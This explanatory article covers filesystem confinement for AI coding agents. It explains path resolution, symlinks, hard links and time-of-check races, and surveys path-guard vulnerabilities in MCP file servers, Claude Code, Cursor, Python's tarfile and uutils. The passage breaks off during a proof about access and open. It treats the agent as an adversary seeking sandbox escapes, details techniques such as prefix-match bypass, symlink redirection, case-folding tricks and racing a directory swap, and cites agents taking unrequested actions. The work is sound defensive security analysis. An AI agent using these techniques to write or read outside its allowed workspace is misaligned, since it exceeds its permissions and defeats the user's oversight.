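# Filesystem confinement against an AI agent that looks for escapes

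## How a path becomes a file, and what confinement promises

Filesystem confinement means limiting a program to part of a computer's files. The practice is decades old, but coding agents have made it an everyday concern. In a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands, often without a person approving each step. The user normally starts the agent in one directory, and the agent's workspace is that directory and everything below it. An escape is any read or write outside the workspace that the confinement should have prevented, whoever performs it.

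Ordinary Unix permissions do not impose this limit. Each file carries permission bits for its owner, for a group and for everyone else, and the kernel (the core of the operating system, which carries out every file operation) compares them with the user ID of the requesting process. By default, Codex runs with the permissions of a real user and, as OpenAI points out, can do everything that user can do. The bits that let a user open her tax records therefore let her agent open them too. Another mechanism has to restrict the agent, and Unix has long made this awkward because programs ask for files by name, while the kernel acts on objects that have no fixed name.

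### The walk from a path to a file

Every file on a Unix system has an inode, a numbered record that holds the file's metadata (Linux man-pages, *inode(7)*). The file's name is stored in a directory rather than in the inode, and a directory is essentially a table that maps names to inode numbers. A path such as `data/2026/input.csv` is a string of names, called components, separated by slashes. In path resolution, the kernel follows these components one at a time to reach a file. The function that does this is traditionally called `namei` (name to inode), a name that Brown's *Pathname lookup*, in the Linux kernel documentation, traces back to First Edition Unix.

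Suppose a user called Ana keeps a project in her home directory and starts an agent there. The inode numbers are invented.

```
/home/ana/
├── project/                    directory, inode 500  (the workspace)
│   ├── notes.txt               file, inode 501
│   ├── draft.txt               file, inode 501
│   ├── current -> data/2026    symlink, inode 502
│   └── data/                   directory, inode 510
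│       └── 2026/               directory, inode 511
│           └── input.csv       file, inode 512
└── letters/                    directory, inode 600
    └── tax.txt                 file, inode 601
```

The kernel starts the walk at the root directory of the calling process if the path begins with a slash. Otherwise it starts at the process's current working directory, or at an already open directory that the caller passes along with the path. From there, according to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel takes each component in turn, checks that the process has search permission on the directory it has reached, looks the name up there and moves on to the result. Every component before the last has to lead to a directory. The last may be anything, or may be missing, since the caller may want to create it. If Ana's agent asks for `data/2026/input.csv` from inside `project`,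 the kernel goes from inode 500 to 510, 511 and then 512.

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file whose content is another path. The link `current` contains `data/2026`. When the kernel reaches a symlink in the middle of a path, it resolves the link's text, starting from the directory that contains the link, and then continues with the rest of the original path, so `current/input.csv` also leads to inode 512. Brown compares this to editing the path so that the link's text replaces the link's name. If the text begins with a slash, the kernel discards everything before it and restarts from the root. Links may lead to further links, but Linux follows at most 40 in one resolution and then returns an error. When a symlink is the last part of a path, opening it normally opens the file it points to, while renaming or deleting it acts on the link itself.

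The component `..` means the parent of the directory the kernel has actually reached. Given `current/../notes.txt`, the kernel follows `current` to `2026`, steps up to `data`, finds no `notes.txt` there and reports an error. A person reading the string would cancel `current` against `..` and expect Ana's notes. At the process's own root directory, and only there, `..` has no effect, because a process cannot walk up past its root.

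Mounting a filesystem attaches it to a directory. The path to that directory then leads to the top of the attached filesystem instead of to what was there before. Nothing in the path shows where it crosses into the other filesystem, and `..` crosses back. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at a second place in the tree. Linux can also give a process a private mount namespace, which is its own set of mounts, so two processes can use the same absolute path and reach different files.

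The kernel checks search permission on each directory in the path and read, write or execute permission on the file it leads to. None of these checks depends on whether the file is in a workspace, so Ana's agent passes them wherever Ana would.

### One file under several names, one name for several files

In the listing, `notes.txt` and `draft.txt` have the same inode number. They are hard links, two directory entries for one file, and both have equal status. An edit through one name shows up under the other, and if Ana deletes `notes.txt`, the contents survive as `draft.txt`. Linux man-pages' *symlink(7)* explains that hard links may not refer to directories, because loops in the tree would confuse many programs, or to files on another filesystem, because inode numbers are unique only within one filesystem. Symlinks have neither restriction. A symlink points to a name rather than an object,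 and the name need not exist.

The same path can also lead to a different file later. If someone renames `data` to `archive` and creates a new `data` with its own `2026/input.csv`, the old path leads to a new inode, even though inode 512 hasn't changed. If the symlink `current` pointed to `../letters`, the path `current/tax.txt` would start in the workspace and end outside it. A new mount on `data` would change where every path through that directory leads.

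Whether a path lies inside the workspace can therefore be answered only for one walk at one moment, and even a single walk takes time. Brown describes a case he calls fairly extreme, in which one process moves the directory `a/b` to `a/c/b` while another is resolving `a/b/..`, and the second process ends up in `a/c`. The kernel's locks protect its own records from such coincidences, but they do not prevent the tree from changing after a program checks a path and before it uses that path. Time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) races arise in that interval.

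### What stays fixed once a file is open

A program opens a file with the `open` system call, a request to the kernel. The kernel resolves the path once and returns a file descriptor, a small integer that stands for an entry in the process's table of open files. Later reads and writes use the descriptor instead of the path. According to Linux man-pages' *open(2)*, the reference does not change if someone later removes the path or makes it refer to another file. A program can therefore keep using an open file after someone deletes it.

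A program can open a directory in the same way. It gets a descriptor called a directory handle, which keeps referring to that directory even if its name changes. If a program holds a handle on `data`, inode 510, and someone renames the directory to `archive`, a lookup of `2026/input.csv` from that handle still ends at inode 512. The `openat` call can start a walk from such a handle. The Linux man-pages give avoiding races as the first reason for `openat`, since with plain `open` any directory named in the path could change during the call. The handle fixes only the starting point. The rest of the walk follows the usual rules, including those for symlinks and `..`, unless the program uses the newer `openat2`, which, according to the Linux man-page *openat2(2)*, lets trusted programs restrict how untrusted paths resolve.

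An open descriptor can also weaken confinement, because by default it stays open when a process replaces itself with another program. If a launcher still holds an outside directory open when it starts the agent, the agent inherits a reference to that directory, and a check on path text may never be applied. Careful launchers close such descriptors first or set the flag that closes them automatically.

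### The promise

Confinement promises that no operation by the agent, or by another program on its behalf, touches a file outside the allowed set.

Confinement restricts an agent to a set of files, but the person who configures it specifies that set by path. For most files, the path is enough to tell whether the file is in the set. However, a hard link or bind mount can give one inode a name inside the workspace and another outside it, so an edit through the inside name also changes what other programs read through the outside name. Whether a write to such a file counts as an escape depends on whether someone has decided to treat the file as inside or outside the set.

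The set also differs by operation. Writing here includes creating, deleting and renaming files and changing their permissions. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default. According to Anthropic, when the user turns it on, commands can write to the working directory, a per-user temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but they can read the entire computer apart from certain denied directories. Codex in its default mode likewise reads files almost anywhere and writes within the workspace. In both products, then, confinement to a directory mainly limits writing. A command that reads Ana's `tax.txt` under these defaults is not an escape, because nothing was meant to stop it. Anthropic warns that the sandbox's default settings leave credential files readable and advises users to protect the ones they care about.

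An agent can run a compiler from a system directory without breaking confinement, because the new process inherits the limits of the process that started it. But if the agent writes a file, somebody else may run it without those limits. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation, lists shell startup files and directories of executables as places where broad write access can lead to code execution in a different security context. A file inside the workspace can have the same effect if a tool on the host runs it automatically. The agent's code can then end up with the user's full access even though every read and write stayed within the limits.

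"On its behalf" covers more than the agent's own process. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the limits on Claude Code's shell commands also apply to any scripts, programs or subprocesses that a command starts. But a program can act for the agent without descending from it. For example, a backup job or file server with wider rights may open a file because the agent chose the file's name. Such a program is called a trusted helper. Claude Code starts some trusted helpers outside the sandbox, including hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain events) and local MCP servers, which give the model extra tools.

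The term "confinement" goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where it meant stopping a program from leaking its caller's data. Lampson considered ordinary file access control a problem with known solutions, but his transitivity rule applies to files too. If a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must also be confined.

### The adversary, with and without a shell

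Whether a design keeps the promise depends on what the agent can do. This section assumes that the agent can create, rename and delete files and links in its workspace, and that it can run several processes at once, so one can change the directory tree while another program is walking it. The agent can read published security advisories and public source code, including the code for Linux and the open-source runtime that Claude Code's sandbox uses. It can also retry after failing. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance per attempt and ten thousand attempts, that is about 63%. The agent starts without administrator rights on the host, because with them it could bypass the permission checks and rearrange the mounts.

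These assumptions are modest. An ordinary software build creates links, renames files and runs many processes in parallel, and a workspace that forbade all this would be of little use to a programmer. The assumptions also don't require a malicious agent, since text planted in a repository may steer the agent, or it may overreach while trying to finish its task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took benign but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. The survey argues for putting the guarantee outside the model because even a perfectly aligned model can execute a dangerous action if the system around it permits one, and the execution layer can block such an action even when the model has been hijacked.

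Which of these abilities an agent has depends on its tools. An agent with only file tools sends requests to read a path or replace some text, and the program around the model carries them out. It cannot start processes, and it can create a symlink only if one of its tools does so, but it may still come across links in a downloaded repository. An agent with a shell can run any program the sandbox permits and has all the abilities listed above. Arguments about misleading names therefore apply to both agents. Those about changes in the middle of an operation apply mainly to an agent that has a shell or shares its workspace with other running programs. Codex's modes differ in a similar way. According to OpenAI, in read-only mode the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands; in workspace-write mode it can also edit files and run routine commands within the workspace.

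Many agents have both a shell and built-in file tools, which operate under different rules. In Claude Code, the operating system confines shell commands, while Claude Code itself applies permission rules to the built-in tools for reading and editing files. A sandbox setting that denies shell commands access to a file does not stop the built-in Read tool from reading it. The file tools therefore run outside the sandbox, on a directory tree that the confined shell can rearrange.

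### Where the limit can sit

Either a program in front of the files or the kernel can enforce the limit. A path guard is such a program. It takes a path, checks whether its standard form lies inside the workspace (the containment check) and, if so, passes it on for opening. It is easy to write and works on any operating system, but it checks a request before the kernel has acted on it. The kernel handles each operation as it happens, whichever program issues it. Anthropic draws nearly the same contrast within Claude Code. Permission rules check the text of a command before it runs, whereas the sandbox limits the running process and holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". The sandbox uses a system framework called Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux.

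Kernel enforcement restricts only the processes that run inside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, because a component is missing or the platform does not support it, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed. After a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also request to rerun it outside, and the user's settings determine who approves the request. Administrators can switch off both fallbacks.

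A container is the most familiar form of kernel enforcement. It consists of ordinary processes on the host's kernel, which gives them their own set of mounts and root directory. Whoever sets up the container chooses what to mount, typically the workspace through a bind mount, and a file left out has no ordinary path inside. The kernel still resolves paths the same way, but over a smaller tree. Exceptions include magic links, entries in `/proc` that lead straight to a kernel object and can bypass mount-based restrictions. For fully unattended runs, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient and recommends putting the whole agent, including its file tools, behind one boundary. A container can do that, though it shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic rates it the strongest separation of the options it compares. With either one, the agent can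 still change everything in a project directory that the user has mounted writable.

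## Checking a path as text

Suppose for now that nothing in the directory tree changes while a path guard checks a path and passes it on. The check is then easy, and a correct guard would confine an agent that has only file tools. Many published guards have still done the check incorrectly.

### Two ways to tidy a path and two ways to compare it

Lexical normalisation edits the text of a path without reading the disk. It removes `.` components, collapses repeated slashes, and removes each `..` together with the component before it. Canonicalisation follows the path through the real directory tree, as the kernel would, and returns an absolute path with no `.` or `..` components and no symlinks. On Unix systems, the usual library function for this is `realpath`.

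The guard then compares the result with the workspace path. A string-prefix test checks whether the requested path begins with the same characters as the workspace path. A component-by-component test first splits both paths at the slashes. The requested path is inside the workspace if it begins with all of the workspace path's components, in the same order.

In Ana's project, the symlink `current` points to `data/2026`. Suppose her agent asks for `current/../2026/input.csv`, a roundabout but harmless path to her data file. The guard prepends the workspace path to this and gets the following results.

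| Procedure | Result for `/home/ana/project/current/../2026/input.csv` |
|---|---|
| Lexical normalisation | `/home/ana/project/2026/input.csv`, which does not exist |
| Canonicalisation | `/home/ana/project/data/2026/input.csv`, inode 512 |
| String-prefix test | Inside: both strings begin with `/home/ana/project` |
| Component-by-component test | Inside: both begin with the components `home`, `ana`, `project` |

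Both tests give the right answer here, but lexical normalisation handed them the wrong path to judge, because it cancelled `..` against a symlink. The combination that works is canonicalisation followed by a component-by-component test. In Python, for a file that already exists, it takes a few lines:

```python
from pathlib import Path

root = Path("/home/ana/project").resolve(strict=True)

def check(requested):
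    target = (root / requested).resolve(strict=True)  # follow every link
    if not target.is_relative_to(root):               # compare whole components
        raise PermissionError(requested)
    return target
```

The argument that such a guard confines the agent has three premises:

1. The canonical string names the file that the kernel will reach.
2. The containment check compares whole components.
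3. The guard tests every access.

If all the premises hold and the directory tree does not change, no request the guard approves can reach outside the workspace. This reasoning is valid, so the remaining question is whether real guards satisfy the premises.

### A neighbour with a similar name

Much of the public evidence comes from file servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024 as a standard way for AI applications to find and call external tools. The application is the client, and each server is a separate program that offers tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public registry in August 2026. Anyone can publish a server, and its code runs with the user's credentials and access to the user's files.

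Anthropic's filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a model read, write and list files. The user configures the allowed directories, which together form the workspace. The server's code has to keep requests inside them, because MCP does not enforce the limit. A client can use an MCP feature called roots to send a server the list of directories to use, but the 28 July 2026 version of the specification deprecated roots and points developers to server configuration or tool parameters instead.

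Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, reported two flaws in this server to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. One, listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, was a string-prefix test. Beber's *EscapeRoute* explains that the server checked only whether the requested path started with the characters of an allowed directory. A path in the neighbouring directory `/home/ana/project-2025` would therefore pass as part of Ana's workspace, `/home/ana/project`. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), confirms that a path could pass when its prefix matched an allowed directory, and rates the flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10. Anthropic released the fix on 1 July 2025.

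Claude Code had the same defect. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), versions below 0.2.111 used prefix matching instead of comparing canonical paths. To exploit this, an attacker needed a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, and a way to get untrusted text into the model's context. VulDB's *Submit #803495* describes another MCP file server that combined lexical normalisation with a string-prefix test.

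The mistake was still turning up in 2026. Corgea's *Network-AI* reports it in the Network-AI agent runtime (CVE-2026-58481) and describes the maintainer's fix. Since version 5.12.2, a path passes only if it equals the base directory or begins with the base directory followed by a path separator. Network-AI had used the faulty test for both allowed and forbidden directories. When applied to forbidden directories, the test also blocks harmless neighbours, which users are more likely to notice than wrongly granted access.

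It remains unclear how common the defect is among MCP servers. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness, which did not include faulty path checks.

### A refusal that became an approval

Beber's other finding, CVE-2025-53109, challenges the assumption that the path string the guard approves names the file the kernel will reach. The server canonicalised each path and raised an error if a symlink led outside the allowed directories. But the same error handler also dealt with files that did not exist yet, so it checked only the parent directory of the path as the client had written it. If the parent was acceptable, the server approved the original path, with the symlink still in it.

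OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) reports that symlinks within allowed directories can give access to unintended files, again with a severity of 7.3. Version 2025.7.1 fixes both flaws. Under the older numbering scheme, this advisory lists 0.6.3 as safe, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) requires 0.6.4.

The handler existed because a program that creates files must approve paths to files that don't exist yet, and strict canonicalisation fails on them. One file server, according to its description on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, canonicalises the path's deepest existing ancestor and compares the result with the workspace path by whole components. This works as long as the server uses this fallback only for a "does not exist" error. It must refuse the path on any other error.

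The guard must also resolve the path of the workspace. If Ana reaches her project through a symlink, the canonical paths of her files will not start with the path she configured, and a guard that resolves only the requested path will refuse them all. A later version of Anthropic's server, which Glama mirrors, therefore resolves the allowed directories at startup.

*MCP-38* (2026) includes these errors in its classification of MCP threats. Under path traversal, it lists tools that validate a path without first resolving its symlinks, and tools that follow symlinks without checking where they lead.

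### A check at the front door only

A path check can be correct and still fail to confine an agent if some operations skip it. In September 2026, a researcher using the name Eve, who describes the work as automated, reported an example on oss-security, a public mailing list for vulnerabilities in open-source software. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026) examines a file server that is meant to allow access only to configured directories. The server refused a direct request for a file behind a symlink that pointed outside those directories. However, its recursive search checked only the starting directory and then followed symlinks without checking them, so it could return text from files outside the configured directories.

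Eve confirmed this on a running copy of the server and notified the maintainer on 9 September, but had received no reply by the time of the post. The server is a small project. The flaw matters only if a suitable symlink already exists in one of the configured directories, but a downloaded repository can supply one.

A similar gap appeared in a documentation server for Mastra, a framework for building agents. Node.js Security reports that the function for reading a document did check the path, but if the check failed, later code looked, without any check, for directories to suggest to the user. The server then listed directories that should have stayed hidden.

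In both programs the guard sat in one function while other functions also touched the disk. Search, listing, suggestions, previews and error messages all read the filesystem, and a developer who adds one of them has to remember the guard. Changes to existing features can also remove a boundary that worked in an earlier version. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32018* (2025) describes a regression in the AI code editor Cursor that changed which paths its agent could modify automatically. In versions 0.45.0 to 0.48.6, someone could prompt the agent into writing outside the workspace. According to the record, an attack would be highly impractical, partly because the user still saw the edit.

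### Where text and filesystem disagree

The premise about the canonical string also depends on how the filesystem decides whether two names are the same, which no guard controls. `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` are different files on most Linux filesystems but the same file on the usual Windows and macOS filesystems. Canonicalisation removes dots and symlinks, but it may not restore the spelling the filesystem stored.

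Git, the version control system, keeps its settings and some scripts that it runs automatically in a directory called `.git`, and it refuses to check out any file from a project's history into that directory. Git Blame (2014), the blog of Git's maintainer, announced that this protection was inadequate on some systems. Git compared the exact text, but a case-insensitive filesystem would match `.git` in any capitalisation, and Apple's HFS+ also ignored certain invisible Unicode characters. Red Hat's *CVE-2014-9390* adds a third mismatch, the alternative short names that Windows accepts for files. A malicious repository could use any of these to overwrite the settings and make Git run the attacker's commands. The flaw also affected Mercurial, Apple's Xcode and several Git libraries. According to its release notes, Git has refused `.git` in every combination of capitals since version 2.1.4, even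 on case-sensitive filesystems.

Eleven years later, Cursor made the same error with letter case. It guards certain configuration files against changes by its agent, because some of them determine which programs run. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), versions up to 1.6.23 compared the names of these files case-sensitively, so on a case-insensitive filesystem a planted instruction could get the agent to change them and run an attacker's code. The flaw was rated 8.1 for severity. Lakera, the security company that found it, reports that Cursor 1.7 normalises the paths and ignores case when comparing them. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), Cursor's command-line agent had the same weakness and needed a separate fix. In versions up to 1.7.44, other peculiarities of path names on NTFS, the main Windows filesystem, could still be used to bypass the protection, according to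 cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-64108*. Version 2.0 fixed that.

Ignoring case is the right fix for a list of protected files, since at worst the guard protects an extra file, but it can be wrong for a workspace boundary. On a case-sensitive filesystem, `/home/ana/Project` and `/home/ana/project` are different directories, and a containment check that ignores case would let an agent into both. An exact comparison is safer for the boundary, because on a case-insensitive filesystem it only refuses some valid spellings of a path. A guard that uses the same comparison function for both checks will get one of them wrong on some systems.

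The guard also cannot look up which rule applies. In *Unsafe at Any Copy*, Basu, Sampson and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when files move between filesystems with different rules. They concluded that programs outside the kernel cannot determine which rules a filesystem will apply, so extending `realpath` would not solve the problem. Since Linux 5.2 (2019), the common filesystem ext4 can make individual directories case-insensitive, so a single path may pass through both case-sensitive and case-insensitive directories. Filesystems also differ in how they match Unicode characters. NTFS and Apple's current filesystem treat the Kelvin sign as the letter k, but ZFS treats them as different characters even when it ignores case.

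Much software relies on exact filenames. Debian's package manager, dpkg, keeps a database of installed files so that one package cannot overwrite another's. It searches that database case-sensitively. Researchers and dpkg's maintainers found 12,237 filenames in 74,688 packages that would collide on a case-insensitive filesystem. The maintainers then warned users not to run dpkg on such filesystems.

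Even one filesystem's rules can change between kernel versions. In 2024 Linux developers stopped treating invisible characters as ignorable in case-insensitive directories, then reversed the change. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, explained in the message accompanying the reversal that existing disks held hashes computed under the old rule, so files with these characters in their names could no longer be found. Torvalds (2024), in *Re: Unicode conversion issue*, still called ignorable characters "a security nightmare" because they let people bypass the checks that applications base on paths. In April 2025 he argued that filesystems should not have case-insensitive names at all, but programs that work on existing Windows and Mac disks still have to handle them.

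A long path can also make the checked path differ from the file's actual destination. Python's `tarfile` module, which unpacks archives, has a "data" filter meant to keep every file within the destination directory. OSV's *CVE-2025-4517* (2025) records that an archive could write outside that directory despite the filter, with a severity of 9.4. When a path grew too long for the operating system, `realpath` in its default, tolerant mode returned a partly resolved path instead of an error, so the filter checked a path that did not match where the file would go. Python released fixes for versions 3.9 to 3.14. According to SentinelOne's page on *CVE-2025-4330*, a related flaw in the same module, the fixes gave `realpath` a stricter mode.

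Python's June 2025 announcement, *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module*, covers five flaws. In one of them, CVE-2025-4435, a certain error setting caused the module to extract files that the filter had rejected, instead of skipping them as documented. The announcement included a short piece of code for users who could not upgrade, and the maintainers had to correct that code the same morning.

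### Can better guards answer this?

Defenders of path guards can argue that these are ordinary bugs with known fixes. A guard can compare whole path components, deny access on any unexpected error, and check again at each step of a recursive search. Eve likewise writes in the September 2026 report that the problem there is not systemic. Anthropic's reference server, which has about 2.8 million downloads a month, resolves and checks every entry as it descends. Two other file servers, conduit-mcp and j0hanz's filesystem-mcp, also guard their recursion. A fourth server that Eve examined has no stated guarantee of confinement.

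The reply is largely right when the directory tree does not change. Anthropic's server failed on two of the premises in 2025 and now has the protection that the smaller server lacked in 2026. But mistakes in path checks recur. A one-line fix for the string-prefix test was public by July 2025 at the latest, yet a new agent runtime still contained the error a year later. Cursor had to fix the protection of its configuration files three times, each time for a different mismatch or program. How well a path guard works depends on its release and the filesystem it runs on, and developers do better to use a tested library for the comparison than to write their own.

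### Comparing files instead of names

If the guard compares the files themselves, differences in how their paths are spelled do not matter. The `stat` system call takes a path and returns information about the file, including its inode number and the number of the device that holds it. The guard needs both numbers because inode numbers repeat across filesystems. In their experiments, Basu and colleagues used a tool that recorded this pair and the file's name when a program created a file, and reported a collision if a later operation used the same pair under another name.

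To check containment, the guard records the pair for the workspace directory. It then starts at the directory that holds the requested file and climbs through `..`, comparing each directory's pair with the recorded one, until it finds a match or reaches the root. The climb from Ana's `input.csv` passes inodes 511 and 510 and reaches 500, her workspace. The climb from `tax.txt` passes 600 and the directories above it without reaching 500. The kernel looks up every name by the filesystem's own rules, so the guard needs no table of capitals or Unicode characters.

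To protect a file, the guard only needs to compare the requested file's inode with the protected file's, which also catches hard links. If Ana protects `notes.txt` and `draft.txt` is a hard link to it, both names lead to inode 501, so the guard can refuse a request for `draft.txt`, which it would miss if it compared names.

The method also has gaps. A file that does not exist yet has no inode, so a guard that has to prevent the creation of a configuration file must check its name instead. The filesystem may also give a deleted file's inode number to a new file, which makes a stored pair unreliable once the original is gone. The climb can miss hard links because it starts from the directory in which the guard found the name. If a file has one name in the workspace and another outside, the climb from the inside name succeeds. `stat` reports how many names a file has, so a guard can refuse to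 write to any file with more than one, but that number does not show where the other names are. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a paper on confining coding agents that attackers have taken over, includes both a hard-link check and binding decisions to inodes among its defences.

Even if a guard resolves every link, uses the filesystem's own rules for which names are equal, refuses on every error and covers every operation, its check shows only where the path led at that moment. The kernel resolves the path again when a program opens it. *Names Are Not Objects* therefore warns that canonicalising once is not enough if anything can change the tree between the check and the open.

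## The gap between the check and the use

In the Python guard shown earlier, `check` returns a path as text, and the kernel resolves that path again when a file tool opens it. This second resolution determines which file the tool gets, even though the guard based its approval on the first.

Suppose Ana's agent asks a file tool for `data/2026/input.csv`. The guard resolves the path to inode 512, which is inside the workspace, and approves the request. Before the tool opens the file, another process replaces `data` with a symlink to a directory outside the workspace. The tool resolves the path again, follows the new link, and opens a file that the guard never checked. The guard's result was correct at the time of the check but out of date by the time the tool used the path. This is a TOCTOU race (older papers write TOCTTOU). *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*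 (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) credits McPhee with characterising the problem in 1974 as an interval between a validity check and the operation it validates, during which someone can deliberately change the values that the check relied on.

Passing on the canonical path instead of the requested one does not close the gap. A canonical path contains no symlinks when the guard computes it, but any of its components can become a symlink afterwards. Linux's `O_NOFOLLOW` flag makes `open` fail if the last component is a symlink, but as Tsafrir and colleagues point out, it does not cover earlier components. It would therefore miss the link in the example above, which is in the middle of the path.

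### When the gap matters

Many programs check something about a file and act on it later, and the gap between the two is usually harmless. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) gives two conditions that must both hold for the gap to be exploitable. The programming condition is that the program contains two steps, the second of which relies on an assumption from the first. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can make that assumption false between the steps.

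Whether the programming condition holds depends on how the two steps refer to the file. If both use a path, a race is possible. A race is also possible if one step uses a path and the other a descriptor, unless the first step is the call that opened the path to produce the descriptor. If both steps use the same descriptor, no other process can redirect them, because a descriptor refers to the file directly.

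For the environmental condition, Bishop and Dilger proved a simple rule about paths. Let *w*(*x*) be true if an untrusted user can change what the name *x* refers to during the interval. Then

*w*(*d*₁/*d*₂/…/*d*ₙ/*f*) = *w*(*d*₁) ∨ *w*(*d*₂) ∨ … ∨ *w*(*d*ₙ) ∨ *w*(*f*)

where ∨ means "or". A path is therefore only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy component, and for a symlink the same rule applies to the path it contains. In `/home/ana/project/data/2026/input.csv`, the first three names are entries in directories outside the workspace, which a working sandbox keeps the agent from changing. The other three are entries in directories that the agent may write to, so *w* is true for the whole path. The same holds for every file in a writable workspace. A guard for a coding agent thus meets the environmental condition by design, whereas the system programs that the early papers studied met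 it mainly in shared places such as `/tmp`.

The usual test for the condition is also misleading here. Bishop and Dilger advise checking that each component has a trusted owner and that neither the general public nor an untrusted group member can write to it. Ana's directories pass because she owns them and nobody else may write to them, but her agent runs under her user ID, so it can write to them too. The test works only if untrusted parties have their own accounts, so anyone who applies it to an agent's workspace has to count the owner as untrusted.

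The agent also gains nothing from winning a race against a program unless that program has wider rights than the agent. If the agent runs `cp` inside its sandbox and `cp` follows a switched link, the kernel still applies the sandbox's limits to `cp`. The danger comes from programs that work on the agent's tree from outside the sandbox. These include Claude Code's built-in file tools, backup jobs and container runtimes.

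### Risky pairs in ordinary software

A program can contain such a race without an explicit check. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, counted 224 pairs of Linux system calls in which the first call establishes a fact about a path and the second depends on it. The first call may test whether a file exists, or it may create or delete the file, after which the program assumes that the file is there or gone.

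Wei and Pu then monitored about 130 common utility programs on Red Hat Linux 9 from inside the kernel, recording the calls they made. They found potential vulnerabilities in five: the editors vi, emacs and gedit, the package manager rpm, and a sound server. Test attacks confirmed the flaws in rpm, vi and emacs. The monitoring covered only what the programs did during the tests, so there may have been other vulnerabilities. Between 2000 and 2004 the CERT coordination centre issued 20 advisories about such races, and in 11 of them the attacker could gain full administrator rights. *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution* counts 462 reports of "symlink attacks" in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1998 to 2007, including 106 in 2005.

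These numbers describe old C programs, but a 2026 audit found races in newer code written in a safer language too. The uutils project has rewritten the basic Unix tools, such as `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, in Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided to replace the GNU versions with these, and the security company Zellic audited them. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that the audit found 113 issues, 44 of which received CVE numbers. Because some of the issues were races, Canonical kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in Ubuntu 26.04. According to *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026), the first round covered the most security-sensitive tools and produced 73 findings, seven of them critical and eleven of high impact. A second round on the remaining tools added 40.

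Several of the CVEs are path races of the kind that Wei and Pu listed:

| Tool | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| `cp` (CVE-2026-35359) | Checks by path whether the source is a symlink | Opens the source by path without refusing symlinks |
| `install` (CVE-2026-35356) | Creates the parent directories | Resolves the path again to create the file |
| `mv` between filesystems (CVE-2026-35364) | Removes the old destination | Creates the new destination at the same path |
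| `mkfifo` (CVE-2026-35352) | Creates a named pipe | Sets its permissions by path |
| `split` (CVE-2026-35374) | Compares the input and output paths to avoid overwriting the input | Opens the output by path and empties it |

Only the `cp` and `split` entries begin with an explicit check. In the others, the program relies on the result of its own first step being unchanged. GNU's `mkfifo` avoids the problem by creating the pipe with the right permissions from the start, and its follow-up call does not follow symlinks.

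Another flaw in `cp`, CVE-2026-35357, involves permissions rather than links. `cp` created the copy with ordinary permissions and restricted them later. Any program that opened the file in between kept a working file descriptor, because tightening a file's permissions does not affect programs that already have it open.

The audit also found the mistake described in the previous section, where code compares names when it needs to compare files. `rm` has a safeguard against deleting everything under the root directory. In uutils, the safeguard compared path strings, so a symlink leading to the root directory bypassed it (CVE-2026-35349). Comparing device and inode numbers would have caught the symlink. This flaw doesn't require anything to change between the check and the use, and a user can trigger it by accident.

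Coopersmith reports that version 0.8.0 fixed most of the findings. On 1 May 2026 Funk, who contributes to the competing GNU tools and acknowledges a possible bias, still found three in a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04 with that version. They were the `mkfifo` race, a log file that `nohup` left readable to other users, and a flaw in `tail` (CVE-2026-35345), which kept following a path after a symlink had replaced the file. According to heise online's *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0*, that release fixes `nohup`, adds a module that protects copying against races, and extends similar protection to the recursive operations of `cp`, `mv` and `chmod`. The article lists no fix for `mkfifo` or `tail`, so those two flaws may remain.

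According to heise online, the maintainers stress that none of the 44 CVEs is a classic memory error. Rust's guarantees cover a program's own memory, which other processes normally cannot touch, but no compiler can stop another process from renaming something in a shared directory tree.

### The dispute over `access` and `open`

Programmers have tried to defeat these races without help from the kernel, mostly in one well-studied case. Some Unix programs run with the rights of their owner, often the administrator, instead of those of the user. A print program, for instance, may need to write to a queue that users cannot touch, yet it should print only files that the user could read. Such a program can use the `access` call, introduced in 1979, to check whether the user has permission for a path, and then open the path with a separate `open` call. Similarly, an agent's file tool has wide rights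 and must decide which paths to accept from an agent with narrower ones.

Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no sequence of such calls is safe under three assumptions:

1. The program can learn about the user's rights only through the path, not through a descriptor.
2. No call both checks the permission and returns a descriptor, or some other fixed reference to the file, in one step.
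3. The attacker can win every race.

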